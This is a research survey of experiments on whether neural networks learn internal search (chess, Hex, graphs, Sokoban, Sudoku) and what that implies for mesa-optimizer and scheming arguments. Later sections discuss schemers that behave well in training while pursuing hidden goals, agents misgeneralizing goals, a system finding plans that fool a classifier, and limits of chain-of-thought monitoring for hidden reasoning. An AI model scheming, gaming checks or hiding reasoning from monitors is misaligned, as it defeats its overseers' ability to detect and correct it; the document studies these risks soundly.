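Chess research has since moved beyond this work. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) introduced the Chessformer, a transformer adapted to chess. Ruoss and colleagues acknowledge that Chessformers of similar size play better than their own networks and use less computation. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) trained another searchless transformer on answers from Stockfish 17 and tested it on positions unlike those in training. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing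 Transformer* (2026) studies BT4, a Leela network that reaches grandmaster level in a single pass. BT4 is stronger than an older Leela transformer without having more layers. Both have 15, but BT4 has a width of 1,024 instead of 768.

### Look-ahead inside Leela

That older Leela network provides better evidence about search. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied how the network chooses a move in a single pass, without the engine's search program, in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024). The network has 109 million parameters and keeps one vector for each square of the board.

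"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" starts with 900,000 puzzles, each with a known best sequence of moves. It removes those that a smaller Leela network could solve and those that the large one could not, which leaves 22,500. In one example, White gives up a knight on g6, a black pawn takes it, and a white rook then gives checkmate on h4. If Leela looks ahead, it should store information about h4 while it is still choosing the knight move.

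To find out, they changed each position slightly, in a way that altered the large network's choice of move but barely affected the smaller network's. They then ran the large network on the original position, replacing the vector for one square in one layer with the vector from the altered position. Replacing the vector for the square where the third move ends reduced the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, which would lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Excluding the altered square and the first move's target, the most sensitive square gave a reduction of only 0.55.

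Jenner and colleagues also found an attention head that often moves information from the third move's target square to the first's. Setting this one attention weight to zero reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, a larger effect than removing the head's 4,095 other weights together. Other heads follow the moves of particular pieces. Blocking the heads for the relevant piece from carrying information away from the third move's target square reduced the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles. A simple probe predicted the third move's target square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained network.

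The interventions show that Leela uses information about a future move when it chooses the current one, which better evaluation alone would not require. But Jenner and colleagues followed a single line of play and did not test whether Leela compares several lines. They also chose positions where look-ahead was likely. The effects were weaker when the first and second moves ended on different squares.

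*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the analysis and found information in the network about positions up to seven moves ahead. It also reports evidence that the network considers several sequences of moves, which would come closer to search, although the behaviour varies greatly between positions. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) applied the same tests to puzzles whose solutions the network seems to find and then lose. It concludes that learned preferences can override look-ahead, so a network can contain a useful search-like procedure and still play a move that the procedure does not support.

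These results do not show that scale produced the look-ahead. Jenner and colleagues used the smaller Leela network to select puzzles but did not examine its internals for look-ahead. Running the same interventions on networks of several sizes, such as those of Ruoss and colleagues, would show whether the effects grow with size or whether larger networks mainly evaluate positions better.

### Training in place of search in Hex

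*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured how training can replace search at play time. Jones used AlphaZero's method to train about 200 networks to play Hex on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. In Hex, two players take turns placing pieces, and the first to connect their two sides of the board wins. During training, a tree search guided by the network finds better moves than the network would choose alone, and the network learns to imitate them.

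Until play was perfect, each tenfold increase in training compute added about 500 Elo points on every board. Each one-step increase in board size multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by seven, so a 9 × 9 board needed more than 100,000 times as much as a 3 × 3 board. An agent with twice its opponent's compute won about two thirds of its games. Jones notes that the win rate would be the same if each player drew random numbers in proportion to its compute and the highest number won. The resemblance may be a coincidence, but it suggests that more compute might give an agent more strategies rather than a new way of thinking. According to *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024), other researchers found similar scaling in Connect Four and Pentago.

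Strength in Hex rose smoothly with compute, although Jones had expected that a sudden insight might appear as a spike in performance. The deep goal-reaching agents, by contrast, improved in jumps. The Hex curves could hide sudden changes in individual networks, because they take the best result at each level of compute from runs that varied depth, width and training time, and because ratings average over many games. They also don't show what depth contributed.

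On the 9 × 9 board, an agent trained with ten times as much compute could search about one-fifteenth as many positions at play time and be equally strong. For example, it could search about four positions instead of 60. This trade-off continues until the network plays without any search.

The network may have learned to search internally, or it may evaluate positions accurately enough that it doesn't need to search. To distinguish the two, researchers could build positions that look similar but take different numbers of moves to resolve, then test networks with different numbers of layers on them. If the gain comes from search, deeper networks should solve longer sequences, and altering the vectors for future moves should change their choices. If it comes from better evaluation, accuracy should depend more on how closely a position resembles the training data than on the length of the solution.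 The star-graph experiments already control the number of steps, whereas Ruoss and colleagues graded their puzzles by how often people solved them. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* tested BT4 on positions with checkmate in one to five moves, so the positions for such a comparison already exist.

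## What the experiments agree on and where they differ

Making a network larger helped the robot agents and the chess transformers, made no difference on star graphs, and led to worse results on Sudoku. Part of the conflict comes from training, which differed between experiments as much as the networks did. The table compares ten experiments.

| Experiment | Varied | Held fixed | Training signal | Data | Outcome |
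|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, Guez and colleagues | 1 to 9 layers, 1 to 9 ticks | nine modules applied per move | points for each box and each finished level | 450,000 or 900,000 levels, repeated | 9 layers beat 3 layers with 3 ticks on medium levels only; 1 layer with 9 ticks did worst |
| Sokoban, *Looped Actor* | 1 block run once or up to 16 times, or 16 separate blocks | width, training settings | rewards | 900,000 levels, repeated | looped block solved about twice as many levels as separate blocks |
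| Mazes, Bansal and colleagues | ticks in testing, up to 2,000 | parameters, 9 × 9 training mazes | every pixel of the route | 50,000 mazes, repeated | solved 74 of 100 mazes of 201 × 201 squares |
| Shuffled graphs, Saparov and colleagues | 0.9 to 60.4 million parameters | 31-node graphs, optimizer settings | next node | fresh graphs, mixed lookaheads | larger networks did not learn more easily |
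| Star graphs, Xu and colleagues | 8 to 32 layers, width 128 to 512, 1 to 8 heads | all other settings | first node | 100,000 graphs of one depth, repeated | no version learned four steps |
| Graphs in sentences, Pythia models | 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters | training compute | final answer | lookahead rises as the model improves | longest lookahead rose from 9 to 94 |
| Ring of 16 nodes, Sesodia and colleagues | 4 layers looped 8 times, or 32 layers | effective depth | final node | number of hops rises gradually | looped network learned at more learning rates |
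| Sudoku, Huang and colleagues | 2 blocks looped 21 times, or 42 blocks | layers applied | every cell | 1,000 puzzles and altered copies | looped 32.6%, separate 2.6% |
| Robot tasks, Wang and colleagues | 4 to 64 layers, up to 1,024 on one task | learning rate, batch size | any state the agent reached can serve as a goal | fresh experience, 100 to 400 million steps | scores rose between 1.8-fold and about 1,000-fold |
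| Chess, Ruoss and colleagues | 9 to 270 million parameters | training positions | winning chance after each legal move | 15.3 billion examples | gain of 274 rating points |

No two rows differ in only one column, so any explanation of why two experiments disagree is an inference and not a controlled result.

### Width and parameters

Larger networks tend to learn the easy part of a task sooner. In the graph sweep by Saparov and colleagues, larger networks needed fewer examples to reach the first plateau, at a loss near 1. At that loss, a network gives the correct answer a probability of about 37%, roughly what it would get by guessing between two or three neighbours of the start. The plateau may be the stage that Xu and colleagues saw on star graphs, where a network can name a neighbour of the start but cannot yet trace a branch. If so, extra size helped networks learn to name a neighbour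 sooner but had no clear effect on learning to trace a branch.

Xu and colleagues also found that the first stage generally takes longer when the start has more branches, so their small network may just have needed more training to complete that stage with ten branches.

The network that learns fastest does not always end up best. Guez and colleagues also trained agents to cross a 32 × 32 grid with obstacles. After one million steps, VIN, a small network with planning built in, solved 80% of levels and DRC(3,3) solved 30%. After ten million, VIN solved 97% and DRC(3,3) solved 99%. The counts that Saparov and colleagues made after 236 million examples might also have changed with more training.

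Width improved final results in chess and on Roy and Saparov's grids, where better evaluation or a good set of coordinates can make up for having fewer steps. But it did not replace steps that a task required, as Anokhin and colleagues showed with wide single-layer Sokoban agents.

### Untied depth

Adding layers did not help the star-graph networks, but it helped the robot agents a great deal. The star-graph networks already had enough layers and got no credit for a partial solution. The robot agents started with four layers and could learn from almost everything they did.

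Depth helped the robots only in combination with other design choices. Wang and colleagues found that deep networks did much worse without layer normalization, which rescales the values inside each layer, or with the common ReLU function instead of the smoother Swish. Adding layers to the critic helped more on Arm Push Easy, adding them to the actor helped more on Ant Big Maze, and the humanoid needed both. Earlier researchers had found little benefit from depth and reported that enlarging the actor made agents worse. Wang and colleagues could have reached the same conclusion with different design choices. The graph transformers already had normalization and shortcut connections, so a missing component of this kind is less likely to explain their failure.

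The nine-layer Sokoban agent's small lead over DRC(3,3) on medium levels shows how much separate weights and a larger memory help when the number of steps is the same. It doesn't show that more steps would help.

### Ticks and loops

Repetition works best on tasks that apply one operation many times, such as filling dead ends or moving along a ring. It works less well when a task has stages that need different operations, which may explain the results for the single-module Sokoban agent and the cellular automaton.

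A looped network also has to preserve its partial results from one step to the next. When Guez and colleagues replaced the DRC's ConvLSTM with an ungated recurrent module, training became unstable and results varied widely between runs. A gated module with half the ConvLSTM's parameters did almost as well as the original. For the maze networks, receiving the input again at every step was just as important.

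Looping also requires the researcher to decide in advance when the network should finish, a choice that an ordinary network does not require. In *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026), training checks the answer only after a chosen number of loops. A sweep over loop counts therefore changes both the number of steps and the point at which the answer has to be ready.

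### Counting the whole computation

Larger networks can need fewer examples but more arithmetic, as in the depth-first experiments of Saparov and colleagues. The star-graph experiments of Xu and colleagues can also be compared by arithmetic. The arithmetic for one example is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, so multiplying parameters by examples processed gives a rough total.

| Model | Parameters | Examples processed | Product | Most steps learned |
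|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer | 1.6 million | 50 million (100,000 graphs, 500 times) | 80 trillion | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 7 billion | 10,000 | 70 trillion | 3 |
| Qwen 3-8B | 8 billion | 10,000 | 80 trillion | 4 |
| Qwen 2.5-32B | 32 billion | 2,000 | 64 trillion | 4 |
| Qwen 3-32B | 32 billion | 2,000 | 64 trillion | 5 |

The products are nearly equal, although the written instructions in the Qwen prompts add some computation. In each Qwen family, a model four times as large learned one more step from a fifth as many graphs, using about the same compute. These are single runs, and pretraining used far more compute than any of this training. Still, the larger Pythia models also searched further at equal compute, and by a much wider margin because they had a curriculum.

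The Qwen models also had little time to escape a plateau. The 7- and 8-billion-parameter models were trained for about 310 updates and the larger ones for about 250, compared with about 49,000 for the small transformer. A model that fails at six steps may therefore only have had its training stopped too soon.

Deeper robot agents took longer to train, and the gain in score varied by task. On the open-ground humanoid task, the 64-layer agent took about seven times as long as the four-layer agent and scored 52 times higher. On Ant Hardest Maze, it took almost five times as long and scored 1.8 times higher. Wang and colleagues also measured how long the 64-layer agent needed to overtake the final score of SAC, the standard algorithm. On seven of the ten tasks, it did so in less time than a full SAC run. But on the open-ground humanoid task, it needed 6.4 hours, while the full SAC run took half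 an hour.

### Three differences in training

Whether training used **mixed or fixed difficulty** explains the sharpest contradiction. A six-layer network learned lookaheads of 20 steps when its training graphs included every shorter lookahead, but 32 layers were not enough to learn a lookahead of four when every graph required exactly four.

**Whether the training data is fresh or fixed** can reverse the effect of size. With a fixed set of Sudoku puzzles, the larger network fitted the training set but failed on new puzzles. With fixed recordings, the deep robot agents mostly performed worse as layers were added, while fresh experience gave the largest gains from depth in the table. However, Wang and colleagues found that a simpler method, which imitates recorded actions, improved with depth on one fixed set. Frydenlund's standard transformers failed on star graphs even though every graph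 was new, so fresh data is not enough when the difficulty is fixed.

The experiments differ in whether they give **dense or all-or-nothing feedback**, that is, whether a partial solution reduces the error. A maze network is scored on every pixel and a chess network on every legal move it evaluates, but a star-graph network's error doesn't fall until the whole chain of lookups works. Written steps make the feedback dense, and with them the Qwen models had no trouble with deep star graphs. Mixing easy and hard examples has a similar effect, because a network that can do only two lookups already gets some of the examples right.

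These differences explain why some networks learn to search and others don't better than they explain when a larger network has an advantage. Saparov and colleagues used fresh graphs of mixed difficulty, and size still did not help. Their depth-first networks also had feedback on every step but struggled with larger graphs. The Pythia result came from much larger, pretrained models and an ordered curriculum, and any of these could be why size mattered there.

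### What a failed sweep can miss

A sweep can stop before the point where a network improves. On Humanoid U-Maze, performance jumped at 64 layers and the agents first vaulted the wall at 256, so a sweep from 4 to 32 layers would have shown almost no improvement. The star-graph sweep ended at 32 layers and the graph sweep at 60.4 million parameters. Neither rules out an improvement at a larger size, although the star-graph networks already had several times as many layers as four lookups require.

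Some jumps may result from how researchers measure performance. Saparov and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Schaeffer and colleagues, which found that the choice of metric can make abilities seem to appear suddenly. On the robot tasks, a graded measure such as the remaining distance to the goal could show progress that the time-based score misses.

The threshold for success can also differ between models in the same experiment. Xu and colleagues tested the Qwen models on 2,048 graphs but GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 on 100. Their threshold for ruling out guesswork is higher when the test is smaller. With ten branches, a model needs 26% accuracy on 100 graphs but about 13% on 2,048. With two branches, the figures are 72% and about 55%. GPT-5.4 narrowly missed the threshold on ten-branch graphs with six steps, but the same accuracy would have passed easily on the larger test.

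In the size sweep, Saparov and colleagues trained on balanced graphs but measured test error on naive ones, which usually have a lookahead of one or two. Low test error on naive graphs is therefore weak evidence of deep search, and the training error on balanced graphs is the better guide.

The number of runs limits what a failure can show. If a network fails in every run, its true success rate could still be fairly high:

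| Failed runs, with no successes | Highest success rate compatible with the result (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 4 | 53% |
| 14 | 19% |
| 40 | 7% |

The star-graph sweep has only one published result for each setting, but at four steps all 40 settings failed, covering eight networks and five numbers of branches. If the settings all had about the same chance of success, that chance was probably below 7%. The results are therefore good evidence of failure at four steps under these training conditions, but not of a difference between any two settings.

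Most of the sweeps used the same training settings for every size. Saparov and colleagues kept the learning rate and weight decay fixed, and Wang and colleagues published one set of settings for all depths. The ring experiments show how much this can matter, since the 32-layer network's success depended on the learning rate. If the settings were chosen for the small network, a gain from a larger or looped network is probably real and may be underestimated, but a failure could be due to the settings. The bias can also favor the larger or looped network if the settings happen to suit it.

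Guez and colleagues dealt with this problem unusually well in one comparison. They tried 102 combinations of settings for VIN on Sokoban and averaged the five best runs. For DRC(3,3), they fixed the settings and averaged five ordinary runs. VIN still did far worse, so poor tuning probably doesn't explain the gap.

### Changing several quantities at once

None of the experiments in the table varies depth, width, loops and data together. The closest is the data experiment by Guez and colleagues, which combined two network sizes with three training set sizes and tested each network on easy and medium levels. It separates the effect of data from that of the network, but the two networks differ in layers, ticks and parameters, so it doesn't show which of these differences mattered. Jones varied depth, width, training time and board size in Hex but did not test looped networks. Anokhin and colleagues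 varied layers, memory and compute budget but kept the data the same.

Changing one quantity at a time can hide effects that appear only in combination. Wang and colleagues found that larger batches, meaning more examples in each training update, hardly helped the four-layer humanoid agent but did help the deeper ones. Someone who tested batch size only on the small network would have dismissed it and then underestimated the benefit of depth.

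A full combination of three depths, three widths, three loop counts, two kinds of data and three learning rates, with five seeds each, takes 810 runs. That would take a lot of compute for language models, but not for a star-graph transformer with 1.6 million parameters. A 40-run experiment could test the explanation above, using two network sizes, fixed or mixed difficulty, and fixed or fresh graphs, with five seeds for each of the eight combinations. If difficulty matters most, both sizes should fail at four steps on graphs of a single depth, even when the graphs are fresh, and both should succeed when shallower graphs are included. If the larger network then reaches deeper graphs than the smaller one, size helps once training provides a path to the solution. Xu and colleagues call for a systematic study of how the amount of data affects the depth that models can learn.

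## What the results imply for arguments about mesa-optimizers

Hubinger and colleagues published their argument about mesa-optimizers in 2019, before most of these experiments, and deliberately kept it theoretical. They expected mesa-optimizers mainly in systems more advanced than those of the time, and thought that producing one sooner would probably require an artificial setup. Networks trained on mazes and graphs are setups of this kind, and researchers can use them to test the argument's premises one at a time.

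### Six premises

Hubinger and colleagues list conditions that make training more likely to produce a network that searches. The first two below concern the task, and the other four concern the network and how it learns.

1. On varied tasks, search generalizes better than fixed responses, because it works out a good action for each new instance.
2. Training favours simple policies, and a short search procedure can stand in for a long list of specific responses.
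3. Training improves a network in small steps, so it finds a search procedure only if the half-finished versions along the way also perform well. Hubinger and colleagues call this reachability.
4. The greater a network's capacity, meaning the range of algorithms that training can find in it, the more likely that range is to include search.
5. A stronger bias towards simple solutions, for example from shared weights, favours search. A penalty on running time has the opposite effect.
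6. Statefulness, the ability to save results and return to them, favours search because it gives the network more time to compute.

These premises do not include the claim that a capable network must search. Hubinger and colleagues conjecture that the smallest or shallowest circuit that solves a problem is never a mesa-optimizer, because pressure to compute quickly favors doing the work during training rather than in the network. The premises also do not specify what a mesa-optimizer would search for, and that question needs separate arguments.

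### Varied tasks reward general rules

Hubinger and colleagues support the first premise with a toy calculation. They measure optimization in bits, where one bit halves the number of remaining options. Suppose training supplies *P* bits in total, and an environment contains *N* situations that each need a different policy. Building a network that can search with *x* bits of its own uses up *f*(*x*) of the training bits. Training has to divide the rest among the situations, while the network can apply its whole search to the one it faces. Each situation then receives

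(*P* − *f*(*x*)) / *N* + *x*

Suppose *P* is 10,000 and each bit of search takes 50 training bits to produce. With ten situations and no search, each situation receives 1,000 bits. If training uses half its bits to produce search, each situation receives only 500 + 100 = 600. With 100 situations, each receives 100 bits without search and 50 + 100 = 150 with it. At this rate, search helps when there are more than 50 situations.

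The puzzle experiments have an enormous *N*, since nearly every test graph or maze is new. As the premise predicts, the networks that did well on new instances had learned a procedure instead of memorizing answers. But the calculation covers only tuned responses and search, and other general procedures exist. The maze network DT-Net, for example, mostly seems to follow a rule called dead-end filling. Variety makes memorizing useless, and training can then produce whichever general procedure is easiest to learn.

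Hubinger and colleagues wrote that a network trained to play chess well without a built-in search program would plausibly have learned something like a tree search. Later networks did play well, and the results partly agree with this prediction. Leela uses information about a later move when it chooses the current one, and Cruz reports signs that it considers several lines. Nobody has shown whether the transformers of Ruoss and colleagues play well because they look ahead or because they judge positions well. These transformers also learned from the evaluations of Stockfish, which does search, so much of the searching took place before training began.

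### Compact networks need not search

Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the second premise with a network that trains on one long maze. Writing down every turn takes many bits, while a general path-finding program is short. Strong enough pressure for short descriptions could therefore produce a solver for all mazes from a single example.

Looped networks are a fair test of this idea, because Hubinger and colleagues name weight sharing as one source of such pressure. On Sudoku, a small looped network solved far more new puzzles than a much larger untied one, so compactness favoured a method that generalizes. Whether that method was search is less clear. HRM, a related network, got stuck on wrong answers and sometimes failed on grids with a single cell missing, which should be the easiest case for a solver that tries digits and undoes the wrong ones.

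In *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, Vendrov (2022) disputes the premise that training favors search. The shortest program for a task is often a search, but it may be extremely slow. Bogosort, for example, is a very short sorting program that shuffles a list at random until it is in order. Human programmers like short programs because their time costs more than the machine's, but gradient descent, the usual training method, adjusts a computation of fixed size, which Vendrov puts at no more than 50 steps in a row. Computation used to try out candidates can't be used to improve a direct policy, so he expects training to produce something closer to a bundle of heuristics.

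The graph experiments weaken this objection for tasks where the parts of a search can run in parallel. Search can then take few layers, as in path merging, which covers 20 steps in six layers because every node updates at once. Vendrov also allows an exception for tasks with few regularities to exploit, such as randomized mazes, but mazes are a poor example because those without loops have a regularity that dead-end filling exploits.

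The two sides also mean different things by search. Vendrov uses the word only for a process that evaluates several candidates and returns the best. Wentworth (2022), in *What's General-Purpose Search*, replied that training may favour search because some heuristics work across many problems and because a search can call itself on subproblems. In the discussion under Vendrov's post, he describes a general search process as one that takes in a problem from a broad class and returns a solution. He argues that people who solve hard problems rarely list options and spend most of their effort on subproblems and analogies. He considers the general ability to solve problems the one that matters for mesa-optimizers. By his standard, none of the small networks qualifies, because each handles a single family of puzzles.

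### Capacity without a path to it

The experiments contradict the shortened form of the argument that people sometimes give, "a network capable enough to search will search". Zhang and colleagues set BERT's parameters by hand so that it reasoned correctly, but ordinary training did not find such a setting. After staged training, the small transformer of Xu and colleagues could hold a six-step strategy, but it discovered only three steps when trained on answers alone. In the sweep by Saparov and colleagues, larger networks did not learn to search more easily than small ones.

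Hubinger and colleagues make the weaker claim that capacity helps if training creates an incentive for search. In their third premise, they anticipate the main obstacle, which is that an optimization algorithm is complex enough that much of it may have to be in place before performance improves. This closely describes the difficulty with star graphs of a single depth, and mixing in easier graphs removed it.

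Reachability therefore explains more of the results, both failures and successes, than any other premise. It also suggests that capacity matters when training can lead a network to search. The larger Pythia models searched much further than the smaller ones when trained with a curriculum, as the fourth premise predicts for a network that has both an incentive to search and a way to learn it.

### Memory and repeated steps

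In *Searching for Search*, NicholasKees and janus (2022) asked what transformers lose by not being stateful. Information in a transformer only moves up through the layers, which limits the number of sequential steps. If a search needs the same subroutine several times, such as one for scoring positions, the network has to learn it separately in each place. They expected both limits to discourage search that repeats its operations many times.

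The results from looped networks support this reasoning. These networks learned long walks on a ring of nodes at more learning rates than ordinary networks of equal depth did. Kohli and colleagues also showed that repeating layers lets a network reuse stored facts. Memory made an even larger difference in Sokoban, where a single-layer agent without it solved hardly any levels.

Even together, however, memory and repetition are not enough to produce search. The flat LSTM had both but did badly at Sokoban, and DT-Net has both but mostly fills dead ends. Search does not strictly need them either. The graph transformers of Saparov and colleagues learned the same merging operation separately in several layers, and a ResNet without memory represented its planned moves in Sokoban. Statefulness seems to make any long computation easier to learn, including search.

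### Small networks and poor data

Someone who expects mesa-optimizers can reply that the toy models are too small. Even the largest network in the graph sweep is tiny beside current language models, and a capability it lacks may appear in larger ones. Xu and colleagues tried to answer this objection with GPT-4o and GPT-5.4. They think the limit is unlikely to vanish abruptly in the strongest current models, but their evidence comes from one family of graphs.

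A better reply is that ordinary pretraining may already act as a curriculum, because text written by people contains problems of every difficulty, from one inference to long chains. Some results from Xu and colleagues support this. Without any solved examples or training on star graphs, GPT-4o reached a skill between 0.57 and 0.77 at three steps, depending on the number of branches. GPT-5.4 reached 0.78 to 0.88 at four steps, a depth the small transformer never learned. General training evidently gave these models a shallow ability to search.

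Pretraining on the same varied text did not get GPT-4o past five steps, even with a little fine-tuning, though this is weak evidence of a fixed limit. Pretraining text lacks the careful ordering that mattered in the curriculum experiments. A developer who wanted deep internal search could probably train for it, at least on a narrow task. Whether it develops without anyone intending it depends on how closely ordinary data resembles such a curriculum, which nobody has measured.

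Hubinger and colleagues suggest that a system that predicts people has to reason about how people pursue goals, and might reuse that reasoning to pursue goals itself. Maze and graph experiments can't test this because mazes and graphs, unlike text, don't require a system to predict people.

Another worry is that a network may acquire search suddenly. In the training runs of Xu and colleagues, accuracy stayed at the level of guessing and then jumped to nearly perfect, so a test shortly before the jump would have shown no sign of the ability. Change across model sizes looks more gradual, as with the Pythia models. A sudden gain on one kind of graph would also fall well short of the general ability that Wentworth describes. Still, the jumps are a good reason not to assume that a network that fails a test for search will keep failing it as training continues.

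### Search in written reasoning

A model that searches poorly in a single pass can still search well by writing out its steps. Each written step becomes input for the next pass, which gives a transformer the memory and repetition it otherwise lacks. Xu and colleagues found that all their Qwen models handled 20-step graphs once they learned to write out the route. Limits on internal search are therefore weak evidence about what a model can do when it writes out its steps.

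Whether written search counts as mesa-optimization depends on where the boundary of the system lies, but people can read it, which Xu and colleagues see as an advantage. Chain-of-thought monitoring means checking a model's written reasoning for signs of deception or harmful plans. It is reliable only if the model needs to write its reasoning down, not if it merely tends to. Xu and colleagues infer that current models do need to write out complex plans, which gives monitoring a safety margin. They also cite Emmons and colleagues, who found that written reasoning tends to reflect a model's actual reasoning when the model cannot do the task without writing it down.

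The inference has several limits, some of which Xu and colleagues acknowledge:

- Star graphs contain no local clues. Proofs and computer code may contain some, and these could help a model learn longer hidden computations.
- The strictest limit is on discovering a strategy from final answers. Models trained on five steps could carry out up to eight, and a curriculum or the gradual removal of written steps took networks further.
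- The task asks for one answer token. A model that writes a long reply runs a pass for every token, and later passes can draw on the internal results of earlier ones, so it has more room for hidden work than the test allows.
- A harmful decision may need only a few steps. A limit of five to seven would not force a model to write down a short plan.

Xu and colleagues call written reasoning a fundamental necessity in an appendix, but in the introduction they write that their results do not imply that deeper latent planning is impossible. The introduction's claim fits the evidence better. The margin depends on training, and a developer could shrink it unintentionally by rewarding short reasoning.

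### Heuristics and the counting of goals

Many researchers doubt that networks search much at all. NicholasKees and janus think transformers may use "a giant bag of heuristics", and the experiments contain clear examples of heuristics, such as predicting that two nodes are connected because both have many edges. But networks can also combine heuristics with search. In 2023, researchers who trained small transformers on mazes, and credited janus with the idea, expected any learned search to run over heuristics, for instance by treating a whole corridor between two forks as a single step.

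This makes search hard to rule out. Chess masters remember real positions better than novices because they store groups of pieces as single units, and they lose this advantage when the pieces are placed randomly. A network may likewise search over compressed units that probes don't detect. *Searching for Search* adds that a network may look for constraints, such as threats in chess, instead of listing moves. Taufeeque and colleagues found no scores for competing plans in their Sokoban agent, but this may rule out only one form of search. In *Searching for Searching for Search*, Hudson (2024) considers the concept of search so troublesome that this line of research may not be worth pursuing.

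*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) disputes an argument, set out by Joe Carlsmith, that training will probably produce a schemer, an AI that behaves well during training because it secretly pursues other goals. According to this argument, well-behaved systems need fairly specific goals to earn high reward, whereas a schemer could have almost any goal, so there are "more" schemers for training to find.

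Belrose and Pope build a parallel argument with a false conclusion: far more functions fit the training data and fail elsewhere than fit it and generalize, so training should almost always produce networks that fail on new data. In one experiment, networks learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 of the 100 million possible pairs. Almost every function that fits those examples gives wrong answers on the other pairs, but the trained networks generalized. They say the error is treating every possibility as equally likely.

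Similarly, the experiments on scale illustrate that a larger network contains many more parameter settings that search, but this doesn't make training more likely to reach one. The criticism also applies to part of the original argument, where Hubinger and colleagues say that most mesa-optimizers that do well in training would have the wrong objective because many more wrong objectives than right ones fit the training data.

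Defenders of the counting argument reply that the possibilities should be weighted. In the comments on the essay, Hubinger points out that simple functions correspond to more parameter settings than complicated ones, so a proper count predicts that networks generalize. Steven Byrnes adds that there would still be many simple goals other than the intended one. He concedes that such reasoning also counts against a network being able to deceive, but says the debate concerns AI powerful enough to do so. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) states that the larger group is the better bet only without a strong reason to expect the smaller one. The dispute is therefore about which solutions training tends to produce, and small networks give mixed evidence. DT-Net learned a rule that relied on every start in its training mazes having a single open neighbour, but a little variety in training removed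 some failures of this kind.

Belrose and Pope also doubt that networks will store a goal separately from the machinery for achieving it. Such a design takes extra capacity, because the machinery must also handle goals that never come up. The results from the graph networks suggest when that extra capacity is worthwhile. Every training example gives a new goal, so a network needs a procedure that works for any of them. In Sokoban the goal never changes, so training puts little pressure on a network to separate it from the rest.

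The results give less support to another of their arguments, that deep networks behave like collections of shallow ones, in which chains of if-then reasoning are hard to build. Path merging is such a chain, with several merges that each depend on the one before, and models reliably learned it when trained on the right data.

### Searching, and searching for an objective of its own

The concern about mesa-optimizers combines two claims, that a trained network searches and that it searches for whatever scores well on its own objective, which may differ from the one training rewarded. The experiments on depth, width, loops and training address the first claim but provide very little evidence about the second.

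In most of these experiments, the goal is part of the input, so changing that part changes what the network searches for. NicholasKees and janus call this kind of search retargetable and expect general-purpose search to have this property. Such a network could help someone with a harmful goal, but its success does not show that training gave it a goal of its own.

Sokoban comes closer, because the agent has to carry the aim of the game in its parameters. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) reports that a Sokoban network is a mesa-optimizer, citing its internal planning process and learned value function. It contrasts this with earlier work that called transformers mesa-optimizers because they fit a line to examples in their prompt, a task with no agent acting in a world. It also identifies channels in the network's memory that carry planned paths. Changing these channels affected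 behaviour more than changing the directions that earlier probes had found. Those probes had also picked up channels that merely correlate with the plan, which may partly explain why Taufeeque and colleagues saw weak effects.

The evidence that the network plans is stronger than the evidence that it has an objective. Its preference for shorter paths is implicit in how it plans, whereas Hubinger and colleagues require a mesa-optimizer to have an explicitly represented objective. A value function is also less surprising in an agent trained to estimate its future score. Even if the network is a mesa-optimizer, its objective might be the one its designers rewarded.

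Good behaviour in training can't settle that question. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that earns reward when a lamp lights up, which always happens ten seconds after the agent presses a button. An agent that wants light and an agent that wants to press buttons act identically, and training selects for behaviour. They would act differently only if the button stopped working.

A network can also pursue the wrong goal without any evidence that it searches. In an experiment by Langosco and colleagues, described in a comment on Belrose and Pope's essay, an agent learned to collect a coin that was always at the right end of a video game level. When the coin was elsewhere, the agent still ran to the right. Placing the coin at random in a couple of percent of training levels fixed the problem. A simple habit of moving right would explain the failure as well as any internal plan. Vendrov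 suspects that AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game StarCraft, performs at a very high level without weighing many possible actions. Harmful behaviour might therefore not need search, so failing every test for search would not show that a network is safe.

Search also does not guarantee that a system will pursue a goal coherently. Belrose and Pope describe a hospital system that asks a language model for many operation plans and picks the one that a classifier considers least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. With more candidates, they expect the system to find plans that fool the classifier, such as cleaning the operating room forever and never operating, but they do not expect it to scheme against lawsuits. Hubinger and colleagues assume that search provides enough structure for a coherent objective, but say in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient.

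A Sokoban agent could test the second claim. Researchers could train it on levels where every target lies next to a wall, then move the targets into the open and read the planned box routes from its memory. If the routes led to the new targets, the agent would have learned the intended goal. If the agent planned competent routes to empty squares along the wall, it would be searching for the wrong thing, like the agent that learned to seek red objects instead of doors. Repeating the test with agents of different depths and numbers of ticks would show whether scale changes what a network searches for as well as how far ahead it can look.
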